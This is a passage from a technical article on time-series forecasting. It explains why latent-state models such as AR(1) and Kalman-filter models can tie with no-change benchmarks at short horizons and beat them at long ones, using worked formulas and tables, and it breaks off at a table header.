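# Forecast horizon and model complexity: why a latent-state model can lose to simple benchmarks at short range and beat them at long range

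## Horizons, benchmarks and latent states

Forecasting a time series means predicting the future values of a quantity, such as an interest rate or a company's sales, from its past and from related data. The best method often depends on how far ahead the forecast reaches. In *Forecasting the term structure of government bond yields*, Diebold and Li (2005) forecast the three-year US Treasury yield with a model built on three unobserved factors. The model's typical error one month ahead was 0.279 percentage points, the same as for a forecast of no change. Twelve months ahead, its typical error was 0.918 points, compared with 1.237 for the no-change forecast.

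This pattern is odd because far more unexpected things can happen in a year than in a month, so one might expect a model that adds nothing to a one-month forecast to add nothing to a one-year forecast either. Explaining it requires some terms, most of which are shared by forecasters in economics, meteorology and machine learning.

### Origins and horizons

The forecast origin is the date on which someone makes a forecast, and the forecast may not use data from after that date. The forecast horizon, written h, is the time between the origin and the target date. With monthly data, a bond trader's January forecast for the following January has h = 12.

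The quickest way to test a method is to cut the series once, fit the method to the earlier part and compare its forecasts with the later part. *Rolling Origin* (Svetunkov, 2025) explains that in this "fixed origin" test, an outlier or a sudden shift in level can make a poor model look better than a more suitable one. The test has a worse problem when used to compare methods across horizons. As *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) observes, one series and one origin give only one forecast at each horizon, so a ranking of two methods at twelve months would rest on a single error from each, which is not enough.

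Rolling-origin evaluation addresses both difficulties. The forecaster forecasts from a first origin, moves the origin forward one period, adds the new data, forecasts again, and continues until the sample ends. The table below uses the dates of Diebold and Li's exercise, with January 1994 as the first origin and December 2000 as the last month of data.

| Forecast origin | Data available to the model | Target at h = 1 | Target at h = 12 |
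|---|---|---|---|
| January 1994 | January 1985 – January 1994 | February 1994 | January 1995 |
| February 1994 | January 1985 – February 1994 | March 1994 | February 1995 |
| … | … | … | … |
| December 1999 | January 1985 – December 1999 | January 2000 | December 2000 |
| November 2000 | January 1985 – November 2000 | December 2000 | outside the data |

Longer horizons leave fewer forecasts to check. On these dates, there are 83 one-month forecasts and 72 twelve-month ones. The data in the second column always start in January 1985, so this is an "expanding window". A "rolling window" instead keeps a constant length by dropping the oldest month each time a new one arrives. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend expanding windows for short series, where every observation matters.

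Evaluations also go wrong in the second column. Hewamalage and colleagues define data leakage as any use of information that would not have been available at the origin, and they warn that it happens easily when someone smooths or normalises a whole series before splitting it. The forecasts then look better than they could have been at the time.

A last choice is whether to report accuracy at each horizon separately or average it over all of them. In *fev-bench*, a collection of 100 forecasting tasks for testing modern models, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) average the errors over every step from the first to the last. They also avoid reusing a dataset at several horizons, arguing that the resulting tasks would be correlated and add little. Both choices are sensible for ranking models in general, but they would hide a case like the bond yields, because a model that ties at the first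 step and wins at the twelfth gets one middling score. Horizons are worth reporting separately because, as Hewamalage and colleagues point out, short-term dynamics may dominate one step ahead but be irrelevant 400 steps ahead, where trend and seasonality may matter most.

### Error and skill

Write yₜ₊ₕ for the value that eventually occurs h periods after origin t, and ŷₜ₊ₕ for the forecast of it made at t. The mean squared error (MSE) at horizon h is

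MSE(h) = the average, over all origins t, of (yₜ₊ₕ − ŷₜ₊ₕ)²

Squaring stops positive and negative errors from cancelling and makes one large miss count more than several small ones. The RMSE is the square root of the MSE and is in the units of the data. The bond-yield errors above are RMSEs.

An MSE on its own tells a reader little, since some series are simply harder to forecast than others. *It's TIME* (2026), a paper on forecasting benchmarks, makes this complaint about the usual error measures, and adds that even a comparison with a naive baseline leaves open whether the forecasts are good enough to use. A comparison does at least show whether a model earns its keep. The usual summary is skill:

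skill = 1 − MSE(model) / MSE(benchmark)

In an invented example, a model's errors at four origins are 1, −2, 1 and 0, and the no-change forecast's errors for the same targets are 2, −2, 0 and −2. The squared errors average 1.5 for the model and 3 for no change, so the model's skill is 1 − 1.5/3 = 0.5. A perfect forecast would score 1, one as good as the benchmark would score 0, and a worse one would score below 0, with no lower limit. The model's MSE is 50 per cent lower than the benchmark's, but its RMSE is only about 29 per cent lower (1.22 against 1.73), so it is worth checking which measure a published percentage refers to. Diebold and Li's figures for the three-year yield imply a skill of zero at one month and roughly 0.45 at twelve months.

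Skill is always measured against a specific benchmark and can change when the benchmark does. Definitions of skill also differ. Shchur and colleagues use absolute or quantile errors instead of squared errors, divide each model's error by that of a fixed baseline, and take the geometric mean of these ratios across tasks.

### Three simple forecasts that are hard to beat

The no-change forecast, also called persistence or the random-walk forecast, sets ŷₜ₊ₕ = yₜ at every horizon. No forecast can improve on it for a random walk, in which each value equals the previous one plus an unpredictable shock with a mean of zero. The latest value of such a series contains all the information in the past values that helps predict the future. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that a more elaborate method can beat the no-change forecast on a random walk only by chance. They count stock prices and wind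 speed among the many practical series that are close to random walks.

The historical-mean forecast, which meteorologists call climatology, sets ŷₜ₊ₕ to the average of past values. It ignores today's conditions, so it is a weak forecast of tomorrow's temperature, but it is a strong forecast of the temperature on a given date next year if the average is for that time of year. When a series keeps returning to a stable average, its present value becomes less relevant as the horizon grows, until the average is about all that is left to forecast from. *Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on simple forecasts, describes how a single overall mean of seasonal data is too low in the high season and too high in the low season. The remedy there is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same season of the previous cycle.

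Nau, in *Notes on forecasting with moving averages*, treats the mean and the random walk as two extremes with a spectrum of methods between them. One way to move along that spectrum is the AR(1), short for first-order autoregression. With μ for the mean and φ for a fixed fraction, the model and its forecast are

yₜ₊₁ − μ = φ(yₜ − μ) + shock

ŷₜ₊ₕ = μ + φʰ(yₜ − μ)

If φ is 1, the forecast is no change, and if φ is 0, it is the mean. For values in between, the forecast starts near today's value and moves towards the mean as the horizon lengthens. For example, if φ is 0.9 and the value is now 2 points above its mean, the forecast is 1.8 points above the mean for next month and 0.56 points above it for twelve months ahead.

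The AR(1) is hard to beat because it can approximate either no change or the series mean with very few parameters, but estimating even those few can make its forecasts worse. *Forecasting*, a long review of the field by Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), cites an analytical result by Ca' Zorzi and colleagues on series whose deviations from the mean take more than two years to halve. For these series, an AR(1) with φ estimated from the data tends to do worse than both no change and an AR(1) with φ fixed in advance to imply a half-life of five years. Petropoulos and colleagues give this as the reason no change is so hard to beat in so many studies.

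All of this assumes that researchers have set up the benchmark properly, and often they have not. In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, Hyndman (2026) discusses large pretrained models that forecast new series without further training. Hyndman first advises checking that the statistical baseline "is actually well implemented", because papers in this area routinely claim success after beating under-tuned versions of classical methods. Hyndman also recommends running a rolling-origin test on one's own data, since public leaderboards often use series that the models have already seen in training. Hewamalage and colleagues report that papers at leading machine-learning venues, including some prize-winners, have used non-seasonal benchmarks for long-range forecasts of seasonal series. A model that accounts for seasonality will beat a benchmark that does not, so the margin is not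 evidence that the rest of the model is any good. Diebold and Li were more careful, fitting their own model and every estimated competitor separately for each horizon.

### Latent-state models

A latent-state model assumes that the data are the visible, usually noisy, result of something that nobody observes directly. Petropoulos and colleagues describe the states as variables which are "usually unobserved, but which have some meaning", such as a trend or a seasonal component. In its simplest linear form the model has two equations, here with all variables in deviations from their means:

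State equation: sₜ₊₁ = A·sₜ + ηₜ₊₁

Observation equation: yₜ = C·sₜ + εₜ

The state s may be one number or several. A governs how it moves from one period to the next, and η is a shock that changes it. C translates the state into the observed data, and ε is noise, such as measurement error, that affects only the current reading. An observer sees only y and has to work out how much of each movement came from η and how much from ε.

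The Kalman filter is the standard method for estimating a latent state from observations. It keeps a best estimate of the state and a measure of that estimate's uncertainty, and it updates both with each observation. First it runs the state equation forward one period to predict the new state, adding some uncertainty because a new shock may have occurred. Next it converts the predicted state into a predicted observation and subtracts this from the actual observation. Then it corrects the state estimate by a fraction of the difference. The fraction is larger when the state is more uncertain and the data are less noisy.

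To illustrate the last step with invented numbers, suppose the state is a slowly drifting level, so A and C both equal 1. The current estimate is 100 with a variance of 3, the state shock has a variance of 1 and the observation noise has a variance of 12. The prediction for next month is still 100, but its variance is 3 + 1 = 4. The fraction is therefore 4/(4 + 12), or one quarter. If the new observation is 108, the estimate moves a quarter of the way towards it, to 102, and its variance falls back to 3. The no-change forecast is now 108, while the model's forecast is 102.

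To forecast h periods ahead, the forecaster takes the latest filtered estimate, mₜ, and runs the state equation forward h times with future shocks set at their average of zero. There are no new observations to correct it along the way. The observation equation then converts the result into a forecast of the data:

ŷₜ₊ₕ = C·Aʰ·mₜ

The estimate mₜ must use only data up to the forecast origin. Petropoulos and colleagues distinguish the filter, which estimates the state at each date from data up to that date, from smoothing algorithms, which estimate the state at every date from the whole sample. Smoothed states are the better historical record, but a rolling evaluation that starts its forecasts from them uses data from after the origin. A, C and the variances, which the modeller usually has to estimate as well, must also be estimated only from data up to the origin.

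Most of the models relevant here belong to three families. In a dynamic factor model, a few states drive many series. Diebold and Li's model is of this kind, and its three factors are the level, slope and curvature of the yield curve, although they estimated the factors with a separate regression for each month rather than with the Kalman filter. A local-level model, like the one in the numerical example, has a single drifting level under the noise, and a local-trend model adds a drifting slope. Hidden Markov models replace the continuous state with a few distinct regimes, such as recession and expansion, and a table of probabilities for switching between them; their filter updates the probability of each regime. All three families are still in use. In *Beyond Point Forecasts*, a survey of probabilistic forecasting, Besher, Pathak and colleagues (2026) cover state-space and hidden Markov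 models alongside neural networks and foundation models, and find that no single approach to uncertainty is best across settings.

Some of the benchmarks are special cases of latent-state models. A latent-state model with one state and no observation noise is an AR(1), and if A also equals 1, it is a random walk.

### What "more complex" means

Petropoulos and colleagues judge a model's complexity by the number of its parameters and the form of the relationships among its variables, and they call a model simple if decision-makers can easily understand it. A model can therefore be more complex than its rival because it has more free parameters, more structure, or both. The distinction matters for forecasting because each free parameter must be estimated from limited data, whereas structure fixed in advance needs no estimation, though it may be wrong. The local-level model, for example, has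 an unobserved state and needs a filter, but it has only two parameters (the variances of its two shocks), while an AR(1) has three (the mean, φ and the variance of its shock).

Diebold and Li's model shows the same thing on a larger scale. In the working-paper version, *Forecasting the Term Structure of Government Bond Yields* (2003), they fit a separate AR(1) to each of the three factors, which takes six coefficients at a given horizon, and they fix in advance the one parameter that sets the shape of the curve. They compare it with, among other models, a vector autoregression that has no latent state and needs thirty coefficients to predict each of five yields from the current values of all five. Diebold and Li credit their model's success to its restrictions, and they think even false restrictions can improve forecasts.

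## Why the ranking can reverse as the horizon grows

A model without a latent state can tie with the no-change forecast at one month and beat it at twelve. An AR(1) can do this, and its forecast errors are simple enough to work out by hand.

### The gain from knowing the mean

Take an AR(1) with φ between 0 and 1, and let σ² be the variance of the series around its mean μ. Running the model forward h periods gives

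yₜ₊ₕ − μ = φʰ(yₜ − μ) + new shocks

The left side has variance σ², and so does yₜ − μ. The first term on the right therefore contributes φ²ʰσ², and the new shocks must supply the rest, (1 − φ²ʰ)σ². A forecaster who knows μ and φ misses only the new shocks. The no-change forecast misses them too, and it also ignores the pull of the mean, so its error is

yₜ₊ₕ − yₜ = −(1 − φʰ)(yₜ − μ) + new shocks

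The new shocks are independent of today's value, so the variances of the two parts add up:

MSE(true model) = (1 − φ²ʰ)σ²

MSE(no change) = (1 − φ²ʰ)σ² + (1 − φʰ)²σ² = 2(1 − φʰ)σ²

MSE(historical mean) = σ²

Fraedrich and Ziehmann-Schlumbohm (1994), in *Predictability experiments with persistence forecasts in a red-noise atmosphere*, derive the same split for weather forecasts. Meteorologists call an AR(1) "red noise". The paper calls the first part of the no-change error random and the second systematic. The true model's error is smaller than the no-change error by the systematic part, (1 − φʰ)²σ².

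At short horizons 1 − φʰ is close to h(1 − φ), so the no-change MSE grows roughly in proportion to h and the gain roughly in proportion to h². The gain therefore becomes a larger share of the error as the horizon lengthens. The next table shows this for monthly data with φ = 0.97, where a deviation from the mean takes about 23 months to halve. The errors are in units of σ².

| Horizon (months) | No-change MSE | True-model MSE | Ratio of true model to no change | True model's skill against the historical mean |
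|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.060 | 0.059 | 0.985 | 0.94 |
| 6 | 0.334 | 0.306 | 0.916 | 0.69 |
| 12 | 0.612 | 0.519 | 0.847 | 0.48 |
| 24 | 1.037 | 0.768 | 0.741 | 0.23 |
| 60 | 1.678 | 0.974 | 0.580 | 0.03 |

At one month, a forecaster who knows the process exactly has an MSE only 1.5 per cent below that of a no-change forecast, and an RMSE less than 1 per cent below. Few evaluations could detect a difference that small. At twelve months, the MSE is 15 per cent lower.

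These figures are too small to account for the bond yield results. The true model's skill against no change is (1 − φʰ)/2, which never exceeds one half. To match Diebold and Li's 0.45 at twelve months, φ would have to be about 0.83, but the model would then have a skill of nearly 0.09 at one month, where Diebold and Li found none. Reversion to a known mean explains the direction of their result but not its size. The AR(1) also leaves out measurement noise, which matters most at short range.

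### The same model against the historical mean

The last column of the table shows the opposite trend, with the true model's skill against the historical mean equal to φ²ʰ, which starts near 1 and falls toward zero. Only the benchmark has changed, so the claim that a model "wins only at long range" is partly a claim about the no-change forecast. In a persistent series, that forecast is nearly perfect at short range and very poor at long range, where its MSE approaches 2σ². As Fraedrich and Ziehmann-Schlumbohm point out, this is the average squared difference between two values of the series picked at random.

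The ranking of the two benchmarks reverses at the horizon h where φʰ = ½. Fraedrich and Ziehmann-Schlumbohm treat this as the limit of predictability for the no-change forecast, since beyond it a forecaster does better by ignoring today's value. With φ = 0.97, the limit is about 23 months. It is an example of a crossover horizon, where the more accurate of two forecasts becomes the less accurate.

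Economists usually judge how far ahead a forecast is useful by comparing it with the mean. In *How far can we forecast?*, Breitung and Knüppel (2018) call a forecast uninformative at any horizon where its MSE is no smaller than the variance of the target. They tested the average of professional forecasts from Consensus Economics for the G7 countries and the euro area. Forecasts of GDP growth were informative only about two quarters ahead on average, and forecasts of the main macroeconomic variables were barely informative beyond two to four quarters. If the benchmark had been a no-change forecast, the same forecasts might have appeared to improve with the horizon.

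Breitung and Knüppel recommend the mean as a benchmark only for stationary series, which keep returning to a stable average. If a series wanders without a stable average, skill against the mean tends towards 1 as the sample grows, regardless of how good the forecasts are, because the variance of the target keeps increasing. When φ is near 1, a few years of data are often not enough to tell whether the series is stationary.

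Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, proposes measuring skill against the best weighted average of the no-change forecast and the historical mean. This is a stricter standard because the average is more accurate than either forecast alone. In an AR(1), the best weights at horizon h are φʰ on today's value and 1 − φʰ on the mean. The combination is then identical to the true model's forecast, so the AR(1) has no skill by this standard at any horizon. If a more elaborate model beats the no-change forecast at twelve months but doesn't beat this combination, its advantage comes only from reversion to the mean.

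### What estimation costs

So far the model has beaten the no-change forecast at every horizon, though only slightly at short ones. For the no-change forecast to win at short range, something must make the model less accurate. The obvious candidate is that the forecaster doesn't know μ and φ and has to estimate both from T past observations.

An error in φ passes into the forecast through φʰ. For a small error e, φʰ moves by about hφʰ⁻¹e, and the forecast moves by that amount times today's deviation from the mean. An error d in the mean moves the forecast by (1 − φʰ)d. The variance of the estimated φ is roughly (1 − φ²)/T, and the variance of the estimated mean is roughly σ²(1 + φ)/((1 − φ)T). Putting these together gives the estimation cost to first order, meaning that it keeps only the terms that shrink in proportion to 1/T:

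cost of estimating φ = h²φ²ʰ⁻²(1 − φ²)σ²/T

cost of estimating μ = (1 − φʰ)²σ²(1 + φ)/((1 − φ)T)

Ca' Zorzi, Muck and Rubaszek (2015), in *Real Exchange Rate Forecasting and PPP*, use the same formula, written in terms of the variance of the shocks, and credit it to Fuller and Hasza. The mean is hard to estimate because neighbouring months of a persistent series contain much of the same information. By this formula, ten years of monthly data with φ = 0.97 give an estimate of the mean about as precise as one from two independent observations.

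With T = 120 months and φ = 0.97, again in units of σ², the result is as follows.

| Horizon (months) | Gain over no change | Cost of estimating φ | Cost of estimating μ | Estimated-model MSE | No-change MSE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0009 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0601 | 0.0600 | 1.001 |
| 6 | 0.0279 | 0.0131 | 0.0153 | 0.3345 | 0.3341 | 1.001 |
| 7 | 0.0369 | 0.0167 | 0.0202 | 0.3841 | 0.3840 | 1.000 |
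| 8 | 0.0468 | 0.0206 | 0.0256 | 0.4319 | 0.4325 | 0.999 |
| 12 | 0.0937 | 0.0363 | 0.0513 | 0.6062 | 0.6123 | 0.990 |
| 24 | 0.2689 | 0.0699 | 0.1472 | 0.9853 | 1.0372 | 0.950 |
| 60 | 0.7042 | 0.0487 | 0.3854 | 1.4082 | 1.6784 | 0.839 |

The no-change forecast is more accurate at one and six months, the model is more accurate at twelve, and the ranking reverses between seven and eight months. The no-change forecast's lead never exceeds 0.3 per cent of its MSE, and the model's lead at twelve months is only 1 per cent. With margins this small, an evaluation the size of Diebold and Li's could easily rank the two incorrectly at any of the shorter horizons.

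The ranking reverses because error in estimating φ offsets a smaller share of the model's gain as the horizon grows. At one month, the errors from estimating the mean and φ each offset 55 per cent of the gain, so together they exceed it. The share for the mean stays at 55 per cent at every horizon, because that error and the gain both contain the factor (1 − φʰ)². The share for φ falls to 47 per cent at six months, 39 per cent at twelve and 26 per cent at twenty-four, because the speed at which a series returns to its mean matters less when the forecast is for a date by which it will have returned anyway. The model is ahead once φ's share drops below 45 per cent.

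The ranking reverses only when the sample is of middling length, because both shares are inversely proportional to T. With more than about 131 months of data, the two losses together are smaller than the gain even at one month, so the model wins at every horizon. With fewer than about 66 months, the loss from estimating the mean alone exceeds the gain, so the model never wins. Between these lengths, the no-change forecast wins at short horizons and the model at long ones. The crossover moves out quickly as the sample shrinks, and with 90 months of data it comes after 31 months instead of seven. In terms of the half-life, the time a deviation takes to halve, the model needs a little under three half-lives of data to win at some horizons and a little under six to win at all of them.

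Ca' Zorzi and colleagues have data that can be set beside this. They forecast real exchange rates, which are exchange rates adjusted for differences in price levels, for nine major currencies from 1990 to 2012, and they repeated the exercise with rolling windows of different lengths. For the US dollar, the ratio of the estimated AR(1)'s MSE to that of no change was:

| Estimation window | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months | 60 months |
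|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.04 | 1.17 | 1.38 | 1.55 | 1.78 | 1.87 |
| 15 years | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.13 | 0.91 |
| 20 years | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

With ten years of data, the model loses at every horizon. With fifteen, it loses at short horizons and wins at long ones, and with twenty it wins at every horizon. The euro follows much the same pattern. With fifteen-year windows, the model overtakes the no-change forecast between twelve and twenty-four months for the Swiss franc, the pound and the New Zealand dollar. The Mexican peso model is ahead from the start, while the models for the yen and the Australian and Canadian dollars never overtake the benchmark. These results are encouraging for the theory, but the evidence is limited. The period contains only about four separate five-year spans, and the dollar's 0.91 at sixty months is not statistically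 distinguishable from 1. The losses are also much larger than the formulas would suggest, so simple estimation error cannot be the only cause.

If error in estimating φ causes the reversal, fixing φ in advance should remove it. In the worked example, a forecaster who knew φ would lose 55 per cent of the gain at every horizon but still beat the benchmark at all of them. Ca' Zorzi and colleagues' model with a fixed five-year half-life comes close to this, since they estimated only its mean. At one month its MSE was within 2 per cent of the no-change MSE for all nine currencies. On average it was 3 per cent lower than the no-change MSE at one year, 9 per cent lower at two and 23 per cent lower at five. The advantage still grows with the horizon, but there is no early stretch in which a badly estimated φ makes the forecasts much worse.

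### How far to trust the first-order formula

The formula assumes that μ and φ are stable, and it leaves out small-sample bias. *Estimation Bias in the First-Order Autoregressive Model and Its Impact on Predictions* (2009) describes how least squares, the usual method, tends to estimate φ too close to zero, especially when the true value is near 1. Kendall's standard approximation puts the size of this bias at (1 + 3φ)/T, or about 0.03 in the example. The typical estimate would then be about 0.94, and the model would forecast that deviations halve in 11 months instead of the true 23.

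Magnus and Pesaran (1989), in *The exact multi-period mean-square forecast error for the first-order autoregressive model*, computed the exact MSE of an estimated AR(1) for samples of 10 to 20 observations and up to four periods ahead. They found that the first-order formula agrees quite well with the exact values but misses what happens when φ is close to 1. One of their cases, with φ = 0.8 and 20 observations, can be used to check the reversal. In units of the shock variance, the no-change forecast is more accurate one period ahead (an MSE of 1.111, against 1.155 for the estimated model), the two are almost level two periods ahead (2.000 against 1.991), and the model is more accurate three periods ahead (2.711 against 2.595).

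So the approximation does not cause the reversal. But the first-order formula understates the model's error at the shortest horizon. In this case it gives an MSE of 1.105 one period ahead, which would have put the model narrowly in front. The formula probably also understates the error in the example with 120 months, where the real crossover is likely to come later than seven or eight months and could well come after twelve.

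Turner (2004), in *Local to unity, long-horizon forecasting thresholds for model selection in the AR(1)*, studies this region, where φ is so close to 1 that it is hard to distinguish from 1 in the sample. Turner derives thresholds at which the estimated AR(1) and the no-change forecast have the same expected squared error at a given horizon, and uses them to choose between the two. The thresholds are hard to apply in practice because they depend on how far φ is from 1, which the forecaster cannot estimate well.

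### When the mean is wrong

Estimation error shrinks as data accumulate. A mean can also be wrong because the world has changed, and then a longer sample may make matters worse. Suppose that the model has the right φ but reverts to μ + δ instead of μ. Its forecast is then off by (1 − φʰ)δ, which adds

cost of a wrong mean = (1 − φʰ)²δ²

to its MSE. This is the gain over no change with δ² in place of σ². The factor that makes the model look good at long horizons therefore magnifies a wrong mean by just as much. The model breaks even with no change when |δ| = σ, and it does so at every horizon at once. If the mean is wrong by less than one standard deviation of the series, the model still wins everywhere, by a reduced margin. If it is wrong by more, the model loses everywhere, and loses most at long range.

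With φ = 0.97 and a mean wrong by 1.5σ, the model's MSE is about 2 per cent above that of the no-change forecast at one month and 19 per cent above it at twelve. With the right mean, it would be 1.5 per cent below at one month and 15 per cent below at twelve. The one-month differences are so small that a forecaster watching only that horizon would take a long time to discover that the mean had moved. Forecasters of bond yields faced this problem after 2009, when yields stayed far below their earlier average.

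Something similar seems to have happened to the Portuguese escudo, one of eighteen further currencies that Ca' Zorzi and colleagues tried. The model with a fixed five-year half-life had an MSE 8 per cent above that of the no-change forecast at one month, 39 per cent above it at twelve months and more than three times as high at five years. A steady trend in the real exchange rate would produce the same figures, but under a trend, too, the mean moves away from the value the model assumes.

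The break-even rule holds on average over many forecast origins. On a particular date, the better forecast depends on where today's value lies. If the series has already settled around a new mean, today's value is close to that mean and the no-change forecast does well, while the model pulls its forecast back towards the old mean, to which the series no longer tends to return.

### Why an optimal forecast's error should not fall

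The ratio of a model's MSE to that of the no-change forecast may fall as the horizon grows, but the model's own MSE should not. *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds* (Patton and Timmermann, 2011) explains why. A forecaster predicting December inflation in November still knows everything that was known in June, and could simply repeat the June forecast. An optimal November forecast must therefore be at least as accurate on average as the June one, and strictly more accurate if any relevant news arrived in between.

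The argument requires a stationary series and a forecaster who aims for the lowest squared error. *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* (Fosten, Gutknecht and Pohle, 2023) extends it to quantile forecasts, which give a value that the outcome should fall below with a given probability, such as 5 per cent.

For an optimal forecast, the variance of the target equals the variance of the forecast plus the MSE, so as the MSE rises with the horizon, the forecasts must vary less. In the AR(1), the forecast's variance is φ²ʰσ² and its MSE is (1 − φ²ʰ)σ², which add up to σ² at every horizon. Long-range forecasts that vary as much as short-range ones are a sign that the forecasts are not optimal, and Patton and Timmermann point out that one can check for this without waiting for the outcomes. The check covers only whether the forecasts are consistent with one another, so someone could pass it by inventing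 a series unrelated to the real one and forecasting that series well.

If a model's measured MSE falls as the horizon grows, the reason may simply be that the horizons cover different dates. In a rolling evaluation, the one-month forecasts include targets from the first year that the twelve-month forecasts miss, so if that year was turbulent, the one-month errors will look worse. Comparing horizons on the same target dates removes this problem. Patton and Timmermann show that the rule then holds even when the variance of the shocks changes over time.

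Estimation error is another possible cause. Patton and Timmermann warn that their results need not hold in finite samples when forecasters estimate their models' parameters. Magnus and Pesaran give an example in which the true φ is 0, so past values are useless and the best forecast is the mean at every horizon. With 15 observations, the estimated AR(1)'s MSE falls from 1.160 one period ahead to 1.091 two periods ahead and 1.077 four periods ahead. The estimate of φ is pure noise, and the model multiplies today's deviation from the mean by it to forecast one period ahead. To forecast two periods ahead, the model multiplies by the square of the estimate, which is smaller and so adds less error.

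If neither explanation applies, the forecaster is wasting information, because the revised forecasts are less accurate than the ones they replaced. Patton and Timmermann test for this by checking whether MSE stays the same or rises from each horizon to the next, allowing for sampling error. They applied a set of such tests to the Greenbook, the US Federal Reserve staff's forecasts of output growth and inflation. The usual tests, which take one horizon at a time, often detected no departure from optimality, but several of the tests that used all the horizons together did. An error that rises with the horizon does not prove that a forecast is good. The no-change forecast's MSE rises with the horizon throughout the tables above, and at five years it is well above that of the historical mean.

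## What a latent state adds at short and long range

An AR(1) reverts to a mean without a latent state, but adding one can help a model separate noise from lasting movements, follow a slow trend, pool what many series have in common, or track which of several regimes is in force. Some of these abilities help most with forecasts a month ahead and others with forecasts a year ahead, so the horizons at which a model beats simple benchmarks suggest why it does better.

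### Filtering noise

Suppose the AR(1) is now a hidden state x with variance σₓ², and the forecaster sees only y = x + noise. The noise has variance R and is independent from month to month. The forecaster runs a Kalman filter, and P is the variance of the error remaining in its estimate of today's state.

The no-change forecast takes today's reading at face value. Its error contains the change in x, today's noise and the noise in the future reading:

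MSE(no change) = 2(1 − φʰ)σₓ² + 2R

The model multiplies the filtered estimate by φʰ. It misses the new shocks to the state and the future noise, and it carries forward part of the error in the estimate:

MSE(model) = (1 − φ²ʰ)σₓ² + R + φ²ʰP

The model's gain is the difference between the two:

gain = (1 − φʰ)²σₓ² + R − φ²ʰP

The first term is the gain from reversion to the mean, which is the same as without noise. The rest, R − φ²ʰP, comes from filtering. The no-change forecast uses a noisy reading directly, so its error includes the full R, while the model's error includes only the noise that its filter failed to remove.

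The steady value of P depends on φ, σₓ² and R. Just before a new reading, the variance of the state estimate is M = φ²P + (1 − φ²)σₓ², and the reading reduces it to P = MR/(M + R). With φ = 0.97, σₓ² = 1 and R = 0.05, P settles at 0.032, and each month the filter moves its estimate 64 per cent of the way towards the new reading.

| Horizon (months) | No-change MSE | Model MSE | Gain from reversion | Gain from filtering | Ratio of model to no change | Same ratio without noise |
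|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.139 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.870 | 0.985 |
| 3 | 0.275 | 0.244 | 0.008 | 0.023 | 0.887 | 0.956 |
| 6 | 0.434 | 0.378 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.872 | 0.916 |
| 12 | 0.712 | 0.584 | 0.094 | 0.035 | 0.820 | 0.847 |
| 24 | 1.137 | 0.826 | 0.269 | 0.043 | 0.726 | 0.741 |

The noise here has only a twentieth of the variance of the state, but it raises the filter's one-month advantage over the no-change forecast from negligible to 13 per cent. The state moves so little in a month that noise makes up most of the no-change error (0.10 out of 0.16). Half of that noise is in the future reading, which no forecaster can avoid. The other half is in today's reading, and the filter removes about two fifths of that half.

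The gain from filtering can never exceed R, whereas the no-change error keeps growing for years. Filtering reduces that error by 12 per cent at one month, 6 per cent at six months and 5 per cent at twelve. Reversion reduces it by less than 1 per cent, 6 per cent and 13 per cent at the same horizons. Over the first half-year, the fall in filtering's percentage contribution roughly offsets the rise in reversion's, and the model's relative advantage is slightly smaller at three months than at one.

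A model that beats the benchmark by filtering noise should therefore already beat it at one month. If it only matches the benchmark at one month but beats it at twelve, as Diebold and Li's yield model did, filtering is probably not the reason. Estimation error could offset a small filtering gain at short range, and a latent-state model has more variances to estimate than an AR(1). But in the earlier example with 120 months of data, estimating the AR(1) raised its one-month MSE by less than 2 per cent of the no-change MSE, far too little to offset a gain of 12 per cent.

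### When the benchmark smooths too

This inference depends on the benchmark being the raw last observation. Many forecasters instead use exponential smoothing, which averages past readings, giving older ones less weight, and forecasts no change from that average. This average already filters out much of the noise.

The next table compares the same model with two stronger benchmarks. The first forecasts no change from the model's own filtered estimate. The second is a regression on today's raw reading, with a separate coefficient for each horizon, so its forecasts revert to the mean, but it does not filter readings over time.

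| Horizon (months) | Ratio to raw no change | Ratio to filtered no change | Ratio to regression on today's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.870 | 0.994 | 0.905 |
| 6 | 0.872 | 0.933 | 0.972 |
| 12 | 0.820 | 0.866 | 0.987 |

Against the filtered benchmark, the model appears useful only at long range, even though its filter is working just as well as before. Against the regression, it appears useful mainly at short range, and at twelve months it is only about 1 per cent better. The last column is the fairest measure of what the latent state contributes in this example. A forecaster could have achieved most of the twelve-month improvement over the no-change forecast without a Kalman filter.

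### A slow trend

In a local-trend model, the hidden state includes a slope. Suppose a series rises by b a month on average, with random monthly shocks of variance 1. At a horizon of h months, the shocks alone give the no-change forecast an MSE of h, and ignoring the slope adds h²b². If b = 0.1, the slope is easy to miss at one month, when it accounts for 1 per cent of the no-change MSE, but by twelve months it accounts for 11 per cent.

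However, the forecaster has to estimate the slope. The average change over T months estimates it with a variance of 1/T, which adds h²/T to the model's MSE. The reduction in MSE from including the slope and the increase from estimating it both grow with h², so which one is larger doesn't depend on the horizon. With b = 0.1, the trend model needs more than 100 months of data to beat the no-change forecast at any horizon. With 60 months, its MSE is less than 1 per cent higher than that of the no-change forecast at one month, but 7 per cent higher at twelve. If the slope itself drifts, older data are less informative about its current value, so the effective sample is shorter than T months.

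### Factors shared by many series

Other series can help in the same way as a longer history, because each gives a separate noisy reading of the same state. If the forecaster in the first example had very many series, all driven by x and each with its own independent noise, P would fall almost to zero. The one-month ratio to no change would fall from 0.87 to 0.68, but the twelve-month ratio would fall only from 0.82 to 0.80. Pooling improves the estimate of today's state, which matters less at longer horizons.

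Taveeapiradeecharoen and Aunsri (2025), in *Forecasting in small open emerging economies*, forecast Thai inflation with more than 450 domestic and international indicators. They made forecasts from 132 monthly origins, using expanding windows. Their benchmark was an AR(2) model, fitted separately for each horizon, which forecasts from the two latest values of inflation.

Two of the models use latent factors. The factor-augmented vector autoregression extracts a few factors from the indicators and models them jointly with inflation. The dynamic factor model treats the indicators as noisy readings of the factors, estimates the factors with a Kalman filter, and projects inflation on them. The table gives RMSEs for both models, but the skill figures use MSE.

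| | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
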